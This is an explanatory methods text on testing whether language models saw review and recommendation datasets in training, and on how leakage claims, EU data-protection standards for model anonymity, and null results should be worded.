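The test would give a false alarm on many review datasets. If a file lists each user's reviews together, any competent model will assign that order a higher probability than a random one, because a line starting with U04417 makes another such line more likely. The researcher could keep each user's reviews together and shuffle only the users, but sequential user IDs would also make the original order more probable. A dataset's owner can avoid the problem by shuffling the file once before releasing it. Oren and colleagues did this with their own test sets.

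The test can also miss real exposure if the developer shuffled the lines before training or the model learned from a copy sorted differently, because the published order was then not in the training data.

The larger obstacle today is access to probabilities. In 2023, Oren and colleagues wrote that commercial providers commonly let users query them. By the time of Staufer and Morehouse's 2026 audit, several closed models returned none. For these models, the nearest substitute is the row-completion test of Bordt and colleagues, which also relies on memory of a file's order but needs only text output. It requires much stronger memorisation, though, because the model has to write out the next row rather than just give it a slightly higher probability.

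### Testing whether exposure changed the result

A researcher who cannot rule out exposure can still ask whether it affected the scores, and can learn what an effect looks like by deliberately leaking data to a model. Zhang and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B on part of MovieLens-1M and did the same with a dataset of Amazon book ratings. The recommender's AUC rose by 29.3% on leaked pairs and 2.6% on the rest for MovieLens-1M, and by 11.1% and 1.0% for the book ratings. AUC rose more on seen records than on unseen ones in both datasets, but the gap was much smaller for the book ratings.

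The size of the effect is less certain than the split suggests. Zhang and colleagues report that this recommender's overall AUC on MovieLens-1M rose by 14.6%, to 0.85. But they leaked only about a tenth of the test set, and combining the seen and unseen scores in that proportion gives an overall AUC of roughly 0.78. They drew new samples for some experiments, but sampling alone seems unlikely to explain the gap.

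The overall score is a poor guide to whether leakage occurred, so a researcher who argues that scores are too low for leakage could easily be wrong. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues mixed the leaked records with six times as much data from unrelated datasets, which is closer to what a web crawl contains. They tested seven recommendation methods on the two datasets. AUC rose in six of the 14 cases and fell in eight, even though the training data included test records every time.

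Researchers can't tell which records a closed model has seen, but they can compare its accuracy on published reviews with its accuracy on reviews it cannot have seen. Suppose the dataset's owner held back a random sample of reviews before release, and the model correctly predicts 71% of 1,000 published ratings and 70% of 1,000 unpublished ones. The difference is one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +5. The researchers could then say that exposure probably added no more than five points to the model's accuracy. Narrowing the interval to one point either side of the estimate would take about 16,000 reviews in each group.

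This comparison has a great advantage over a memory test because it measures what the researcher cares about and does not depend on finding the right prompt. It would also detect an effect from data that the model learned from but cannot reproduce.

If the only unseen reviews are those written after the cut-off, a gap in accuracy is harder to interpret, since the model may do worse on them because it knows nothing about new products. A conventional recommender trained only on the older ratings can help to separate this effect from leakage. If its accuracy falls by five points on the new reviews and the language model's falls by six, leakage explains little of the language model's drop.

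#### Swapping in another user's history

Yang and colleagues tried a different test in July 2026. They gave models a user's search query and pairs of products the user had looked at, and asked which product in each pair the user went on to buy. Guessing would score 50%. If the models had simply memorised which product goes with which query, the user's history should make little difference, so the researchers ran 500 sessions with no history, with someone else's history of the same length, and with the user's own history.

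| What the model received | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query alone | 68.3% | 70.8% | 69.1% |
| The query and another user's history | 67.7% | 68.1% | 68.5% |
| The query and the user's own history | 79.3% | 83.1% | 79.5% |

Only the right history helped, which supports Yang and colleagues' conclusion that memorised links between queries and products are unlikely to be the main source of the improvement from histories. That conclusion is narrower than "no leakage" and does not cover the 68% to 71% that the models scored from the query alone. Memorisation could have contributed to those scores, although general knowledge of which products sell well is a simpler explanation.

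Swapping in a stranger's history also cannot show whether a model recalled the answers or inferred the user's tastes. If a model had memorised a user's whole sequence of purchases, the user's own history would be the ideal prompt for recalling the next one, and a stranger's history would be useless. A model that inferred the user's tastes from their history would produce the same pattern. This is not a serious worry for APeB, whose histories came from internal logs, but it matters for public datasets such as MovieLens and the Amazon reviews.

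The benefit of the true history was also much less clear on a harder task, where the models had to rank the purchased product first among about 14. In 500 sessions starting from a vague query, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 24.2% of the time with true histories and 21.9% with shuffled ones. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so chance could account for much of the difference.

### Three ways of wording the claim

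The three papers below all use public reviews to which the model may have been exposed. The first argues that the risk is low, the second that it is unknown but shared between methods, and the third that exposure would not matter.

*GLoSS* inferred a low risk of leakage on Amazon data from Llama's memorisation rates on MovieLens-1M. It cited rates of 12.9% for the 405-billion-parameter version and 5.82% for the 8-billion-parameter version, which was the largest it used. The paper limited the claim to "at least in the case of Movielens", but the Amazon data has different records and probably a different number of copies online.

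A second problem is that 5.82% is not low compared with the effects in the paper. The main measure was Recall@5, the share of users whose next purchase is among the top five suggestions. For beauty products, the best GLoSS model scored 6.81% and the best conventional recommender scored 5.11%, a gain of 1.70 percentage points. The gains were 2.75 points for toys and 0.48 for sports equipment. If the model had recalled the next purchase of 5.82% of users, that alone could account for all three gains.

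Nothing suggests that this happened. That figure covers films and user profiles as well as ratings, and the rate for next purchases could be far lower. The last-item probe in *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* is more relevant evidence, and it hardly ever succeeded on beauty products. Running that probe on the GLoSS models and datasets would have supported the claim better than citing a figure from film data.

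Tan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization*. Their system, BLUE, writes a short profile of each user and uses it to make recommendations from Amazon and Google reviews. They say they cannot rule out that their underlying models had trained on some of this text, which could inflate the absolute scores. They also explain that they use "zero-shot" to mean only that there was no training on the target domain during the experiment, regardless of what the models saw earlier.

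They then argue that exposure is less likely to explain BLUE's advantage, because the rival profile-writing methods use the same underlying models. This is reasonable, but sharing a model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since the same exposure can help some methods more than others. When Zhang and colleagues leaked only MovieLens data, TALLRec's AUC rose by 25.0% and those of two other methods by about 14%, which moved TALLRec from last to first among the three. The leakage in that test was probably much stronger than any in BLUE's models.

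The argument also does not cover competing models trained only on the dataset. When Tan and colleagues trained and tested within each domain, BLUE's average ranking score was 0.330, compared with 0.328 for BERT4Rec, a conventional recommender. Even a tiny benefit from earlier exposure could have put BLUE ahead. Tan and colleagues recommend using data from after the models' cut-off, private logs, or benchmarks whose origin is controlled.

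Utpala, Hooker and Chen (2023), in *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting*, accept that exposure is possible and argue that it is not a major concern. Their method, DP-Prompt, has a language model paraphrase a review to hide the author's style. They tested it on IMDB and Yelp reviews by ten authors each, measuring whether the paraphrase kept the review's sentiment and whether a classifier could still identify the author. With GPT-3.5, the sentiment score did not fall, while the author-identification score on IMDB fell by 46% for a classifier trained only on the original reviews.

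They give two reasons why exposure should not distort these results. No paraphrases of the IMDB or Yelp reviews were available for the models to learn from, and a model that copied a memorised review word for word would reveal who wrote it. The second reason is convincing, because recall would make the method look worse. This kind of argument can be stronger than any memory test, but it has to be made separately for each measure. It would fail for the researcher who wants to predict star ratings, since recalling a rating is the easiest way to predict it.

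It also does not cover everything in Utpala and colleagues' own paper. Their privacy theorem assumes that the model has not trained on the same distribution of private documents, which they concede may be false. The proof never uses this assumption, because it only limits how much the paraphrase can depend on the review in the prompt. The model could still add something about the review's author that it had memorised in training, and the theorem would not limit that.

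### What data protection law requires

The privacy version of "no leakage" has a legal counterpart in the question of whether a model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, addressed it in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. According to the opinion, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and authorities must examine each case. Two probabilities have to be insignificant for the people whose data the developer used:

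- that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
- that queries would produce such data, whether or not the user was trying to obtain it

The assessment has to cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The Board expects authorities to look at how the developer chose and cleaned the training data, what it did to limit memorisation, and how well the model withstands attacks such as membership inference and the extraction of training text. The developer has to document all this.

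Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a different view in a July 2024 discussion paper. It argued that a language model contains no personal data, because training breaks text into tokens and keeps only numerical relationships between them. It concluded that storing a model does not count as processing personal data, and that people's rights apply to what users type in and what the service returns. The argument describes the weights accurately, but it is hard to reconcile with models that can write out a complete phone number or a novel. The Board instead considers what information people can extract from a model.

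Two court decisions from 2025 are relevant to the dispute but do not settle it. In September, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, which had passed written comments to a consultancy with codes in place of names. The court held that a person's opinions are information about that person, but that coded data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people. Reviews filed under encoded identifiers raise much the same question, although a review's content may identify its writer. In November, a regional court in Munich held that song lyrics memorised in OpenAI's models counted as copies, after simple prompts had made the models output them. That was a copyright case, but the court's reasoning is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model stores only relationships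 between tokens.

A failed lookup falls far short of the Board's standard. By the rule of three, 100 misses are still consistent with nearly 300 retrievable users. They also test only one prompt, while the standard covers every reasonably likely method, including methods that need the weights. The researcher could usefully report a hit, since one person's confirmed private data would be strong evidence that the model is not anonymous.

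Checking a model's answers against true records can also count harmful output as a miss. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, discuss Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT named as a guilty party in a foreign bribery scandal in which he had been the whistleblower. A checker would mark that answer wrong and might report no leakage, although the model had connected his name with the right scandal. Binns and Edwards argue that the rights to correct and erase personal data may protect people in such cases better than libel law, though it is still unclear how developers could comply. Those rights can matter even if the false statement never appeared in the training data.

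### Wording a null result

Suppose the researcher gives the model the first half of 100 randomly chosen reviews and none of its continuations matches the second half. "The model has not seen the dataset" would go too far, and so would "the dataset is free of leakage". A defensible sentence would name the test, give the bound and leave the question of exposure open:

On 3 December 2026, we gave the model the first half of each of 100 randomly chosen reviews, with web search off (the model version and settings are in the appendix). It completed none of them exactly, so this prompt would probably recover no more than 3% of the reviews in the dataset. We do not know whether the model was trained on the dataset, or whether such training affected our results.
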